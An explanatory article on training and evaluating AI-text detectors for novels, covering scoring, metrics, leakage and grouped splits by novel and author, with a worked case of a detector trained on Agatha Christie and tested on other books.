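# Testing AI-text detectors on novels and authors they have not seen

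## How an AI-text detector is trained and scored

An AI-text detector is a classifier that labels text as human-written or machine-written. The machine-written text comes from a generator, a large language model like those behind ChatGPT. Universities use detectors on student essays, and researchers have built others for editors and publishers who worry about machine-made novels. Supervised detectors learn from a corpus of texts of known origin. Zero-shot detectors skip that training and measure how predictable a text is to a language model.

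A supervised detector can correctly label nearly every passage in its own corpus but do badly on a novel by a writer outside that corpus. Following one passage through training and scoring helps show why.

### From a novel to a score

Researchers split each novel into excerpts, because a corpus of ten whole novels would provide only ten training examples. In *Using Machine Learning to Distinguish Human-written from Machine-generated Creative Fiction*, McGlinchey and Barclay (2024) split Agatha Christie's detective stories, aiming for about 100 words per excerpt and always cutting at a full stop. One novel yields several hundred excerpts of this length, all with the same author, plot and cast.

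The researcher then labels each excerpt by its source rather than by a judgment of its prose, say 0 for human and 1 for machine. To make the machine half of the corpus, the researcher either gives the generator a human excerpt and asks for a new version (a rewrite) or gives it only an instruction (a prompt-only text).

The program then converts the text into numbers. The simplest method is the "bag of words", which the textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as an unordered set of words with their frequencies. Because this discards word order, "the colonel shot the inspector" and "the inspector shot the colonel" become the same input.

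The detector has one weight for each word in its vocabulary. Words with positive weights count as evidence of machine writing, and words with negative weights as evidence of human writing. To score a text, the detector multiplies each word's count by its weight and adds up the results. The table shows this calculation for a human excerpt and a rewrite of it, using four invented weights instead of the thousands in a real detector.

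| Word | Weight | Count in human excerpt | Contribution | Count in rewrite | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | −0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | 1 | −0.8 |
| got | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| gaze | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 | 1 | +1.1 |
| unravel | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.5 |
| Sum | | | −1.1 | | +1.8 |

This sum can be any number, so the detector converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the sum. The human excerpt scores 0.25 and the rewrite scores 0.86. The detector then compares each score with a threshold, commonly 0.5, and correctly labels the excerpt human-written and the rewrite machine-written.

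The weights are computed from the labelled examples, and there is more than one way to do this. Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, uses only word counts. If "said" makes up 45 of every 10,000 words in the human excerpts and 20 of every 10,000 in the machine excerpts, its weight is the natural logarithm of 20/45, or about −0.8. A word that never occurs in one of the two halves would get an infinite weight and decide the verdict on any text containing it, so the usual method first adds one to every count. Words that occur nowhere in the training texts have no weight, so the detector ignores them, including many of the names in an unfamiliar novel.

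Logistic regression learns its weights by correcting its errors on the training excerpts. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the rule. For each excerpt, the detector computes a probability, subtracts it from the true label, and changes each word's weight by that error times the word's count times a small step size. If all weights start at zero, the first excerpt scores 0.5. If its label is 1, the error is 0.5, and with a step size of 0.1 every word that occurs once in it gains 0.05. Even "the" gains weight, until human excerpts lower it again. After many passes, the words that still have large weights are those that separate the two halves of the corpus. Logistic regression also learns a constant, the bias, which it adds to every sum. In Naive Bayes, the constant reflects how many examples of each kind the corpus holds, and it is zero when the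 halves are equal, as the table assumes.

Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently, so it counts "Hercule" and "Poirot" as two separate pieces of evidence, although they nearly always appear together. Logistic regression can instead split the weight of one piece of evidence between them. Both are linear classifiers, because they only add up weighted word counts. Neural networks can also learn from word order and combinations of words, but they too learn whatever separates the two labelled halves of the training data.

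### Training, validation and test sets

A detector's score on the examples it learned from is a poor measure of how well it will classify new text. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, gives the extreme case of a model that only repeats the labels it has already seen. It would get a perfect score on those examples but could not label new ones.

Researchers divide the corpus into three sets. They fit the detector's weights on the training set and use the validation set, sometimes called the development set, to make choices that training does not, such as the threshold or which of several classifiers to keep. They leave the test set untouched until the end and report the detector's score on it. If a researcher tries twenty settings and keeps the one that does best on the test set, part of that score is luck, and it no longer estimates performance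 on new text.

When data is scarce, a fixed validation set wastes examples that could be used for training. Cross-validation avoids this by dividing the training data into, say, ten parts, or folds, training the detector ten times with a different fold held out for validation each time, and averaging the ten results. With either method, the excerpts can be split at random, which is the default, or by group, which keeps all the excerpts from one novel or one author in the same set.

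### What the scores measure

Suppose the test set has 100 human excerpts and 100 machine excerpts, and the detector with its threshold at 0.5 gives these results:

| | Called machine-written | Called human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine excerpts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human excerpts | 4 | 96 | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix, and most of the usual measures are ratios of its cells.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (90 + 96)/200, or 93%.
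- Precision is the share of machine verdicts that are right: 90/94, or about 96%.
- Recall is the share of machine texts that the detector catches: 90/100, or 90%. The other 10% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector calls machine-written: 4/100, or 4%.

Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is about 93%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector needs both to be high to get a high F1. F1 doesn't count the 96 human excerpts that the detector correctly let through, so it can be high even when the false positive rate is worryingly high.

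Accuracy and precision also depend on the proportion of machine-written texts, an effect that a balanced test set hides. Suppose the same detector, with 90% recall and a 4% false positive rate, is run on 1,000 manuscripts, of which 50 are machine-written. It catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 human ones. Precision falls from 96% to 54%, so nearly half of the flagged manuscripts were written by people. Accuracy rises to 95.7%, although a program that called every manuscript human would score 95%. Recall and the false positive rate do not change, because each is calculated from only one kind of text. They are therefore more useful for predicting how the detector will perform in a new setting, provided that the new texts resemble the old.

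All of these figures depend on the chosen threshold. If it were raised to 0.9, the detector would classify the rewrite in the earlier example, which scored 0.86, as human. False positives and recall would both fall. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector ranks texts no better than chance, and 1.0 means it ranks every machine text above every human text.

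The confusion matrix limits the AUROC to a range but does not determine its exact value. Pairing each of the 100 machine excerpts with each of the 100 human ones gives 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 96 = 8,640 pairs, the machine text scores above the threshold and the human text below it, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 10 × 4 = 40 pairs, the positions are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the other 1,320 pairs, both texts fall on the same side of the threshold, so their order depends on their actual scores. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.864 and 0.996.

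Google's lesson *ROC and AUC* points out that AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. If an unfamiliar novel's style adds 1.5 to the sum for every excerpt and every rewrite of one, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC on that novel. But the human excerpt that was at −1.1 is now at +0.4, and the detector flags it. A high AUROC on new text shows that the detector ranks that text well, but it doesn't measure how many people the detector will accuse at a fixed threshold.

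### Overfitting, which a test set reveals

Some words will be more common in the human or the machine half of a training set by chance. If "marmalade" occurs in three human excerpts and no machine ones, logistic regression will give it a strong negative weight, though the word has no bearing on who wrote a text. With thousands of words and only a few thousand excerpts, there are many such accidents. A detector that learns enough of them, which is called overfitting, can label its training set almost perfectly.

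Accidental patterns in the training data do not recur in the test set, so the detector does worse there. A typical symptom is a training accuracy of 99% with a test accuracy of 84%. The usual remedies are more examples, a simpler classifier, or regularization, which penalises large weights during training so that a word receives one only after repeated evidence. A small gap between training and test scores is good evidence that this kind of overfitting is under control, but it does not show that the detector has learned to recognise machine writing.

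### Two faults that leave no gap

The weight of −0.8 on "said" may partly reflect a real difference between people and generators, and partly the habits of the one novelist in the corpus, who likes plain speech tags and writes "got" where others write "obtained". Training cannot separate the two, because both make "said" more common in the human text. If a different human novelist wrote the same scene without "said" or "got", the sum would lose the −1.6 and −0.6 that those words contributed and rise from −1.1 to +1.1, which gives a probability of 0.75. The detector would then label her writing as machine-generated because her style differs from that of the novelist it was trained on.

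An ordinary test set will not reveal whether a detector has learned habits specific to one novel or author. If a novel has 400 excerpts and 30% of the corpus is randomly assigned to the test set, about 280 of them go into training and 120 into testing. A habit the detector learns from the 280 also appears in the 120, so the training and test scores agree, and both are too high as estimates for other authors. *Sample grouping*, a lesson from the French computing institute Inria, shows the same effect with 1,797 handwritten digits from 13 people. After shuffling, the same person's digits appear in both the training and test sets, and a model can score higher by recognising that person's handwriting.

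The second fault is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one corpus only because of how someone built that corpus. Suppose the human novels date from the 1920s and their printers set "to-day" with a hyphen, while the generator writes "today". A word counter that breaks at hyphens splits the old spelling into "to" and "day", so "today" occurs only in the machine half and gets a weight of, say, +3. This rule works very well inside the corpus, but it would wrongly count against many living novelists. One "today" in the human excerpt above would raise its sum from −1.1 to +1.9 and its score to 0.87.

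*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show why testing on new examples from the same source as the training data cannot reveal shortcuts. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. At least three rules would work: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three would score perfectly on test pictures with the same arrangement. The network had learned position, which the researchers discovered only by moving the shapes. Shortcuts like this work on new examples from the same source but fail on examples from elsewhere, whereas overfitted features fail even on new examples from the same source.

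More data does not fix either fault. Another thousand excerpts from the same novelist contain the same habits, and another thousand rewrites from the same generator still contain "today". Regularization helps little, since it mainly discourages weights that rest on a few examples, and these rest on hundreds. Holding out an entire author reveals a detector that depends on the habits of the others. It does not reveal one that depends on "to-day" if every novel in the corpus comes from the 1920s, because the held-out author's novels use that spelling too.

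Both faults are forms of leakage, in which a detector has information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, trace leakage to how researchers collect, sample or pre-process their data. Their list includes duplicates that appear on both sides of a split, features that stand in for the answer, and test examples from the same people as the training examples. They add that shared origin counts as leakage only if the researchers claim their results hold beyond the sources in the data, which is an important condition for novels. An estate that wants to tell an author's genuine pages from imitations can fairly rely on her habits, so a random split of her work may be a reasonable test. A publisher who wants to screen submissions from strangers needs a test on authors the detector has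 not seen.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that a detector is meant to measure machine authorship, but a high benchmark score shows only that it can separate the labels in that dataset. It could be separating them by topic, genre, length or how the texts were collected.

### Detectors that score predictability

Zero-shot detectors avoid some of this because they are not trained on labelled text. They use a language model, which assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Machine-generated text tends to contain fewer surprising words than human writing. The standard summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, and a low value counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. Four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the last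 word were an unexpected one with probability 0.01, the perplexity would be about 6.3.

Newer methods refine the comparison. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks how far its log-probability falls. The fall tends to be larger for machine text, which usually sits near a peak in log-probability. Binoculars uses a measure called cross-perplexity. Such methods can perform well, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), but they typically need a reference language model and do not show which properties of the text led to the result. If the reference model was trained on a famous novel, the novel's sentences may look highly predictable, which makes the detector more likely to mistake the book for machine text.

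The two families overlap. Some supervised detectors take word probabilities as input features, and zero-shot methods still need a perplexity threshold below which text is flagged as AI-written. *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese detection benchmark, notes that zero-shot methods typically use labelled data to set this threshold. A threshold set on 1920s detective stories may be wrong for a modern thriller, even though no classifier was trained on either.

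## Splitting a corpus by excerpt, by novel and by author

Test texts must be new in the same way as the texts a detector is claimed to work on, so each of the following claims needs a different split. "This detector works on any crime novel" covers authors, plots and decades that the corpus does not contain. "This detector works on submissions to our crime list" is narrower, because the genre and decade stay fixed and, although most of the authors are new, a few are novelists the publisher already publishes. "This detector can tell whether our author wrote her next book herself" concerns a new novel by one known author.

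Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, apply the same rule to medical software that learns from patients' records. A program that will diagnose new patients should be tested on new patients, and one that will forecast a known patient's illness should be tested on later records from that patient. If other hospitals will use the program, it should be tested on records from other hospitals. For a detector, the novelist corresponds to the patient and the excerpt to the single record.

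### What a researcher can hold out

| Held out | What the test can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt | Words that differ between the halves by chance | Everything that excerpts of one novel share: names, plot, the author's habits |
| Novel | Reliance on one book's names and subject matter | The author's habits, and names that recur through a series |
| Author | Reliance on the habits of individual writers | Spelling and conventions common to the genre and period |
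| Genre and period | Reliance on "to-day", inspectors and alibis | Habits of the generator and the prompt |
| Generator | Reliance on one model's favourite words | Errors on unfamiliar human writing |
| Prompt | Reliance on phrasing or length that one instruction produces | Habits the generator has under every instruction |

Holding out an author also holds out all of that author's novels and every excerpt from them. Generators and prompts affect only the machine-written half of the corpus, so a test with an unseen generator measures recall but gives no new information about the false positive rate, which depends on the human-written half.

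A split by author still doesn't reveal shortcuts such as the spelling "to-day". Dorothy L. Sayers is a new author to a detector trained on Agatha Christie, but she wrote in the same genre, country and decades. The choice of held-out group can greatly change the measured error rate. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, the median false positive rate across 18 grouped splits was 3.8%, but it was 31% when the held-out group was search-engine marketing copy. Topic can have a similar effect. *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) began with a random split of 124,195 texts and found that even logistic regression scored too well, because it had learned the vocabulary of each topic. The study then assigned whole topics to training, validation or testing.

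Some tests change several things at once. One evaluation in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses four collections absent from training (news, dialogue, medical questions and film reviews) and machine texts from GPT-4, a generator that is also new to the detector. This is close to real use, but a drop in the score could be due to the topics or the generator. Separating the two effects requires two more tests, each changing only one of them. It also helps to state what a split does not test. *NotAI.AI* (2026), for example, keeps each text and its altered versions together but notes that the detector has already seen every generator, domain and type of alteration in the test set.

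### A detector that memorises its authors

An invented corpus illustrates how much results can differ between a random split and a grouped split. It contains one novel by each of four crime writers, Ames, Birch, Cole and Dunn. Each novel provides 100 excerpts, and the generator rewrites each excerpt once, which gives 400 human and 400 machine texts. Each writer has one pet word that the others never use: "presently", "queer", "beastly" and "forthwith". The pet word appears in 90 of each writer's 100 excerpts but in only 5 of the 100 rewrites, because the generator usually replaces it.

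Pet words appear in 360 human texts and 20 machine-written ones, and are absent from 40 human texts and 380 machine-written ones. Logistic regression fits these counts with a bias of +2.25, the natural logarithm of 380/40, and a weight of −5.14 on each pet word. A text with a pet word has a sum of −2.89 and scores 0.05, while a text without one scores 0.90. In effect, the detector labels a text machine-written unless a pet word identifies its author.

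On a random split, the test excerpts come from the same four novels, so the same proportions hold. Recall is 95%, the false positive rate is 10% and accuracy is 92.5%, the same as in training. If the researcher instead holds out Dunn and trains on the other three, "forthwith" has no weight because it never occurred in training, and Dunn uses none of the other pet words. All 200 of her texts, human and machine, therefore score 0.90, and the detector flags every page she wrote as well as every rewrite.

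By comparison, a simpler detector might look only for the word "unravel". We can suppose this word occurs in 60 of every 100 rewrites and 20 of every 100 human excerpts, whoever the author is.

| Detector | Split | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet words | Random | 95% | 10% | 92.5% |
| Pet words | Dunn held out | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "Unravel" | Random | 60% | 20% | 70% |
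| "Unravel" | Dunn held out | 60% | 20% | 70% |

A researcher who compares the two detectors on a random split will keep the pet-word detector, which is the wrong choice for any claim about new authors. Combining the two does not solve the problem. A detector that uses all five words ranks Dunn's texts with an AUROC of 0.70 because of "unravel", but her lowest-scoring pages still score 0.83, so a threshold of 0.5 flags all her pages. The bias term was fitted to human text that contains a familiar pet word, so text without one gets a high score.

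### Character names

Names are the most obvious vocabulary specific to one book, and how much they leak depends on how the researcher made the machine texts. For example, "Poirot" might occur 160 times in 400 human excerpts of 100 words each from Christie's Poirot novels. If the machine texts are prompt-only and the generator invented their characters, "Poirot" never occurs in them. Naive Bayes adds one to each count, so the weight of "Poirot" is the natural logarithm of 1/161, or about −5.1. That is more than six times the weight of "said" in the earlier example, so one mention of Poirot can outweigh all the other words in an excerpt.

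If the machine half consists of rewrites, the generator mostly keeps the characters' names. Suppose "Poirot" occurs 150 times in 40,000 words of rewrites. The weight is then the logarithm of 151/161, about −0.06, so the name has almost no influence. Text generated from a prompt alone can give a similar result if the prompt names the characters.

Character names can still leak from training to test data when whole novels are held out. Poirot appears in dozens of Christie's books, so a detector that learned his name from one can use it to classify another. Holding out the author removes this leak, but the detector may then do badly because it relied on names instead of learning other words.

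Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, measured how much of a writer's apparent style is specific to one novel. They trained models to identify the author of a passage of 20 to 50 words, using 81 novels by 27 authors. For each author, they withheld one novel completely and tested on it and on unseen sentences from the other two. Every method, from a simple word-counting classifier to fine-tuned language models, did better on the novels it had partly seen. The best models still identified the author of a withheld novel about 6.5 times as often as chance, so they had learned some habits that carry over between books. Masking proper nouns reduced accuracy on the withheld novels by only about 9% for one large model and 4% for another, probably because names rarely carry over to a new book. These models distinguished between human authors, but an AI-text detector can use the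 same novel-specific signals.

### Keeping an original and its rewrites together

Rewrites reduce the leak from names but can cause pair leakage. A rewrite has the same events and people as its original, and often the same phrases. If a random split puts the original in the training set and the rewrite in the test set, the detector has been trained on the content of the test text.

Koshiba and Ida-Kimura (2026), in *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects*, split their corpus by project. They collected 49,683 summaries of Japanese research grants from before ChatGPT, reduced each to bullet points and had two language models each write a new summary from the points. They kept each project's three texts in the same fold, because under a random split the detector could have exploited their similar content and looked more accurate than it was. With this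 split, the detector wrongly flagged 278 of the 49,683 human summaries (0.6%) and missed 149 of the 98,962 machine ones. Grouping by project suits their purpose of estimating AI use in later projects, but it does not hold out either generator, and a researcher with two grants could still have texts in both the training and test folds.

Pair leakage can push a score in either direction. If an excerpt has three rewrites and two are in training, the detector can label the third correctly just because it resembles the other two. If an excerpt has one rewrite and the original is in training, the resemblance leads the detector to mislabel the rewrite as human. Neither result measures how well the detector identifies machine writing. The risk grows with the number of versions. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) uses four paraphrases of each research idea and keeps everything descended from one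 research problem on the same side of the split.

Texts generated from a prompt alone can belong to a group too. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) extracted topic keywords from each document by 412 human authors and had language models write new documents on those topics. The models mostly did not see the human text, but the topics came from it, and the researchers grouped their folds by human author. Similarly, a text generated from the prompt "a country-house murder in the style of Sayers" belongs in Sayers's group. All excerpts from a generated novel belong in one group.

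### The procedure in order

The pseudocode below groups excerpts by author, to test a claim about unseen authors. Testing a claim about new novels by known authors would mean grouping the excerpts by novel.

```
for each human excerpt:    group = its novelist
for each rewrite:          group = the novelist whose excerpt it rewrites
for each prompt-only text: group = the novelist its prompt draws on,
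                           or, if there is none, the prompt itself

final_test = several whole groups, set aside
work       = all the other groups

for each candidate setting:
    for each fold in a grouped k-fold over work:
        train_part = work without the fold
        vocabulary = words chosen from train_part only
        model      = train(train_part, vocabulary, setting)
        record the AUROC on the fold
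        record the cut-off that flags 1% of the fold's human excerpts

setting   = the one with the best average AUROC
threshold = the median of that setting's cut-offs
detector  = train(work, words chosen from work, setting)

freeze the detector and the threshold
measure recall and false positive rate on final_test, once
```

Grouping files by title can treat one novel as two, because publishers retitle books. Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, for example, first appeared in the United States as *Murder in the Calais Coach*. *CHiPS* (Avram and Ţurcaş, 2026), an authorship study of Romanian literature, grouped 400 files by author and title into 392 works, but an audit still found two almost identical texts by one writer under different titles, one in training and the other in the test set. A check for shared passages catches such cases. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* deletes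 any training text that shares a run of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test text.

Avram and Ţurcaş assigned each work to training, validation or testing before cutting it into smaller pieces, so no work could appear in more than one set. They chose settings by grouped five-fold cross-validation, retrained on all the non-test works and ran the test once, on 58 works. They grouped by work rather than by writer because their claim was about known authors.

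Grouped k-fold cross-validation keeps each group whole in one fold. With ten authors and five folds, every round trains on eight authors and tests on two. Leave-one-author-out is grouped k-fold with as many folds as authors. It trains on as many authors as possible, but each round tests on only one, so the results can vary widely from round to round.

Researchers can easily forget to choose a detector's vocabulary from the training texts alone. If they pick the 5,000 words that best separate AI text from human text in the whole corpus and then split it, the held-out novels have already influenced the detector. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list feature selection on training and test data together as a separate type of leakage. A related error is to balance a corpus by duplicating texts from the smaller class before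 splitting it, since copies of one text can then end up in both the training and test sets.

The validation folds need grouping because, as in the Dunn example, a random validation set would lead us to choose the pet-word detector. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, shows this problem in a well-known corpus of real and fake news. He trained on some topics, tested on others, and took his validation set from the training topics. A neural network called DistilBERT reached an F1 of 0.9995 in validation, but 0.689 on the new topics with the original balance of real and fake articles restored.

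New groups can also change the mix of labels, which distorts a comparison, so Verma restored the original balance. His simpler linear model fell from an F1 of 0.99 on a random split to 0.81 on new topics, but it scored 0.94 at the original balance, so much of the drop came from the change in the mix of labels. A corpus with one machine rewrite per human excerpt avoids this problem because every group is half human and half machine text.

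The threshold comes from human excerpts by authors the detector did not see in training. A threshold from the training excerpts would be too low for unseen authors, because the detector has learned the training authors' favorite words. The median threshold still flags more than 1% of some authors' pages, so a cautious researcher could use the highest one.

With few authors, setting several aside for a final test may leave too little to train on. Nested cross-validation instead holds out one author at a time in an outer loop and repeats the whole selection process on the remaining authors. With ten authors, five candidate settings and leave-one-author-out in both loops, each outer round trains 9 × 5 = 45 models to choose a setting and one more for the test, which makes 460 in all. Training that many models is quick if they use word counts but slow if they are large neural networks. Because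 each outer round may choose a different setting, the average score measures how well the method of building a detector works, not how well any one detector works.

Two simple checks can catch mistakes in the code. The first is to shuffle the human and machine labels and repeat the run, which should bring the AUROC down to about 0.5. It did so in *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of German texts in which labels were shuffled within groups. The second is to write automatic tests that fail if anyone removes the grouping by author. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) used both checks. Its detectors, trained on some of 81 writers and tested on the rest, reached AUROCs from 0.93 to nearly 1.00. But text length alone gave an AUROC of 0.88 on the machine texts from GPT-5.5, and holding out authors could not expose this shortcut.

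### Evidence from medicine and crowdsourcing

In medical research, too, a random split can inflate accuracy by putting recordings of the same person in both the training and test data. Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A program trained on three of them and tested on the fourth has little chance of correctly classifying the slow healthy person or the fast patient, so it gets about half the cases right. If each person has ten recordings and these are split at random, accuracy rises to 100%, because the program can recognise each person by their speed and only has to learn, for example, that whoever walks at 0.4 is healthy.

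They then tested the effect on real smartphone recordings of 30 people sitting, standing, walking, climbing or descending stairs, and lying down. When they split the recordings at random, the program's error was about 2%, whether they used two people or all 30. When they split by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. In a simulation, where they could measure the true error on newly generated subjects, splitting by person gave the closer estimate. The gap between the two estimates narrowed with more subjects, because individuals became harder to recognise. A random split is therefore most misleading for a corpus of only two or three novelists.

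This mistake was common in published work. Of 62 studies that predicted medical outcomes from phone or wearable sensor data, 28 split the recordings at random. Their median error was 5.6%, against 13% in the studies that split by person. The difference is in the expected direction, but the split may not explain all of it because the studies addressed different problems.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found a similar effect in language-understanding datasets, for which a small group of paid writers often produces thousands of questions. One person wrote 24% of the examples in OpenBookQA, and a model could identify that person's questions with an F1 of 0.8. The researchers held out groups of five writers and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups, by 12 to 23 points. On two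 other datasets, it fell in roughly half the cases. The drops were smallest on MNLI, the largest dataset, which has over 400,000 examples by 380 people.

A low score on a new writer's questions could mean that the model is unfamiliar with her writing, or only that her questions are hard. To tell which, Geva et al. moved 10% to 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size the same. On OpenBookQA and a second dataset, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity had been the main cause. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed. The same experiment would work with a novelist whose pages a detector keeps flagging, although she would no longer count as an unseen author.

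Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews reporting leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024 their running list had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. One recurring cause, in fields from brain imaging to law, is having texts or measurements from the same source on both sides of the split.

### When the detector will serve known authors

Splitting by author can also make a detector look worse than it will be. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues debate this point in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017). Max Little, a mathematician who had refereed the medical paper, objected that people differ so much that removing one may remove a necessary part of the pattern. The model then fails because it has too little data, and its error overstates that of a model trained on everyone. A detector trained only on Christie and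 tested on Sayers may fail for this reason. Little also warned that splitting by person does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy subjects are young, the model can learn age instead of health, and its results will still look sound under a split by person.

Little suggested running both kinds of split and treating a large difference between their results as a sign that the model recognises individuals. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, describes running both as the current best practice, because one overestimates performance and the other underestimates it.

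In the same exchange, Saeb and his co-authors answered that a tool for new patients should be tested on new patients, so its accuracy on familiar ones does not matter. They noted that, with a small group, a program could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose. Gaël Varoquaux, the other referee, argued that the split should depend on the intended use. He also advised against leaving out one subject at a time, preferring repeated splits with 10% to 20% of the data in each test set. These points address most of Little's objection for a detector that will be used on authors it has not seen. The accuracy estimate will still be somewhat pessimistic, because each fold trains on fewer authors than the final detector will, but this bias shrinks as the corpus gains authors.

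The objection is right for known authors. Like the estate in the earlier example, a publisher that wants to check new books by its own novelists can train the detector on their earlier books and rely on their writing habits. A random split of excerpts is still wrong for this purpose, because the next book will have a new plot and perhaps a new cast. The test should hold out whole novels, preferably the latest ones.

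Many publishers receive manuscripts both from authors in the detector's training data and from authors outside it. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 human-written manuscripts, 600 by known authors and 400 by unseen authors, and the false positive rate is 2% on unseen novels by known authors and 15% on unseen authors. The detector wrongly flags 12 manuscripts by known authors and 60 by unseen authors. The overall false positive rate is 7.2%, which is far from the rate for either group, and five out of six wrongly flagged manuscripts are by unseen authors.

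## A worked case: trained on Agatha Christie, tested on other novels

In December 2024, McGlinchey and Barclay released one of the earlier studies to test a fiction detector on whole novels outside its training data, and they presented it at the artificial intelligence conference ICAART the following year. They worried that people would train language models on a novelist's work and sell the output as "sham books" in that style, and they wanted a lightweight tool that editors and publishers could run themselves. Such a tool has to work on books that weren't available when it was built, mostly by authors who are not in its training data.

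McGlinchey and Barclay also wanted their detector to work on short passages, so they used excerpts of about 100 words throughout. Short passages are hard to classify. Ghostbuster, an earlier and more elaborate detector, had an F1 of 98.4% on stories from a Reddit writing forum, but only about 85% on samples of around 100 tokens, according to Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*.

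They had GPT-3.5 rewrite excerpts from three Christie novels, then trained six standard classifiers to tell the originals from the rewrites. Two of these, Naive Bayes and a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron, passed 95% accuracy. They later repeated the training with six Christie novels.

### Tuning the neural network

Naive Bayes has little to tune beyond the small number it adds to each word count, but a multi-layer perceptron has far more. The perceptron computes many weighted sums of a text's word counts, say 100, each with its own weights. It applies a simple function to each sum, such as turning negative values into zero, and combines the results into a single score. This lets it respond to combinations of words, such as "remarked" in an excerpt that never uses "said". But with a vocabulary of 5,000 words and 100 sums, it has about half a million weights, compared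 with 5,000 for Naive Bayes. The researcher also has to choose how many sums to use, how much to adjust the weights at each training step, and how heavily to penalise large weights, by trying several combinations of these settings and keeping the best.

McGlinchey and Barclay tuned the network against their test set, and its accuracy there rose from 94.74% to 95.03%. On AC3Unseen, a further set of held-back excerpts from the same three novels, its accuracy fell from 94.50% to 92.28%.

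Before tuning, the detector's scores on the excerpts used to choose its settings and on the held-back excerpts were a quarter of a point apart, as one would expect from two samples of the same books. Afterwards they were almost three points apart. The detector classified about three more excerpts in every 1,000 correctly in the set used for tuning, but its errors on the held-back excerpts rose by 40%, from 5.5 to 7.7 in every 100. The new settings probably suited accidental features of the excerpts used to choose them. Some of the drop in accuracy may also be luck, because a neural network starts from random weights and its accuracy varies between training runs.

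New novels and authors did not cause this fall, since all the excerpts came from the same three books. Without AC3Unseen, the researchers would have seen only the rise to 95.03%, and the tuned network would have looked better.

### Results on a new Christie and a Sayers

The excerpts in AC3Unseen were new to the detector, but it had trained on other pages of the same novels, so the name can mislead. Two other sets come from novels that were entirely new to it. DAC1 comes from another book by Christie, and DLS1 comes from *Whose Body?* by Dorothy L. Sayers.

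| Test set | New to the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AC3Unseen | Excerpts only | Recall about 90% |
| DAC1 | The novel | Recall 86% and 82% after training on three novels, 91% and 89% after six |
| DLS1 | The novel and its author | Accuracy 94% to 96% |

DAC1 has two recall figures, one for each classifier. The detectors missed about 10 of every 100 machine rewrites when the book was familiar and 14 or 18 when it was new. After training on six novels, they missed 9 or 11 of every 100 rewrites of the new book.

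One plausible reason for the loss is that a new novel uses words that never occurred in training, and these have no weight. In the invented example of the rewrite that scored 0.86, most of the evidence came from "unravel", with a weight of +1.5. If the generator had written "disentangle" instead, and that word was not in the training data, the sum would have dropped from +1.8 to +0.3 and the score to 0.57. One more "said" would then have changed the verdict to human. A larger training set gives weights to more of the words that a new book is likely to use.

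The improvement with six novels fits this explanation, but it could come from having roughly twice as many excerpts or from having three more plots and casts. To separate the two, a researcher could train on six novels but take half as many excerpts from each, keeping the amount of text about the same as with three. If recall on the new book still rose, variety would be the cause, and a publisher building such a detector should collect more books before taking more pages from each.

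The machine texts were rewrites of human ones, which probably also limited the drop in performance. Rewrites mostly keep the characters' names, so the detector could learn little from names, and new characters affected it less than they would have affected a detector trained on machine stories with invented characters.

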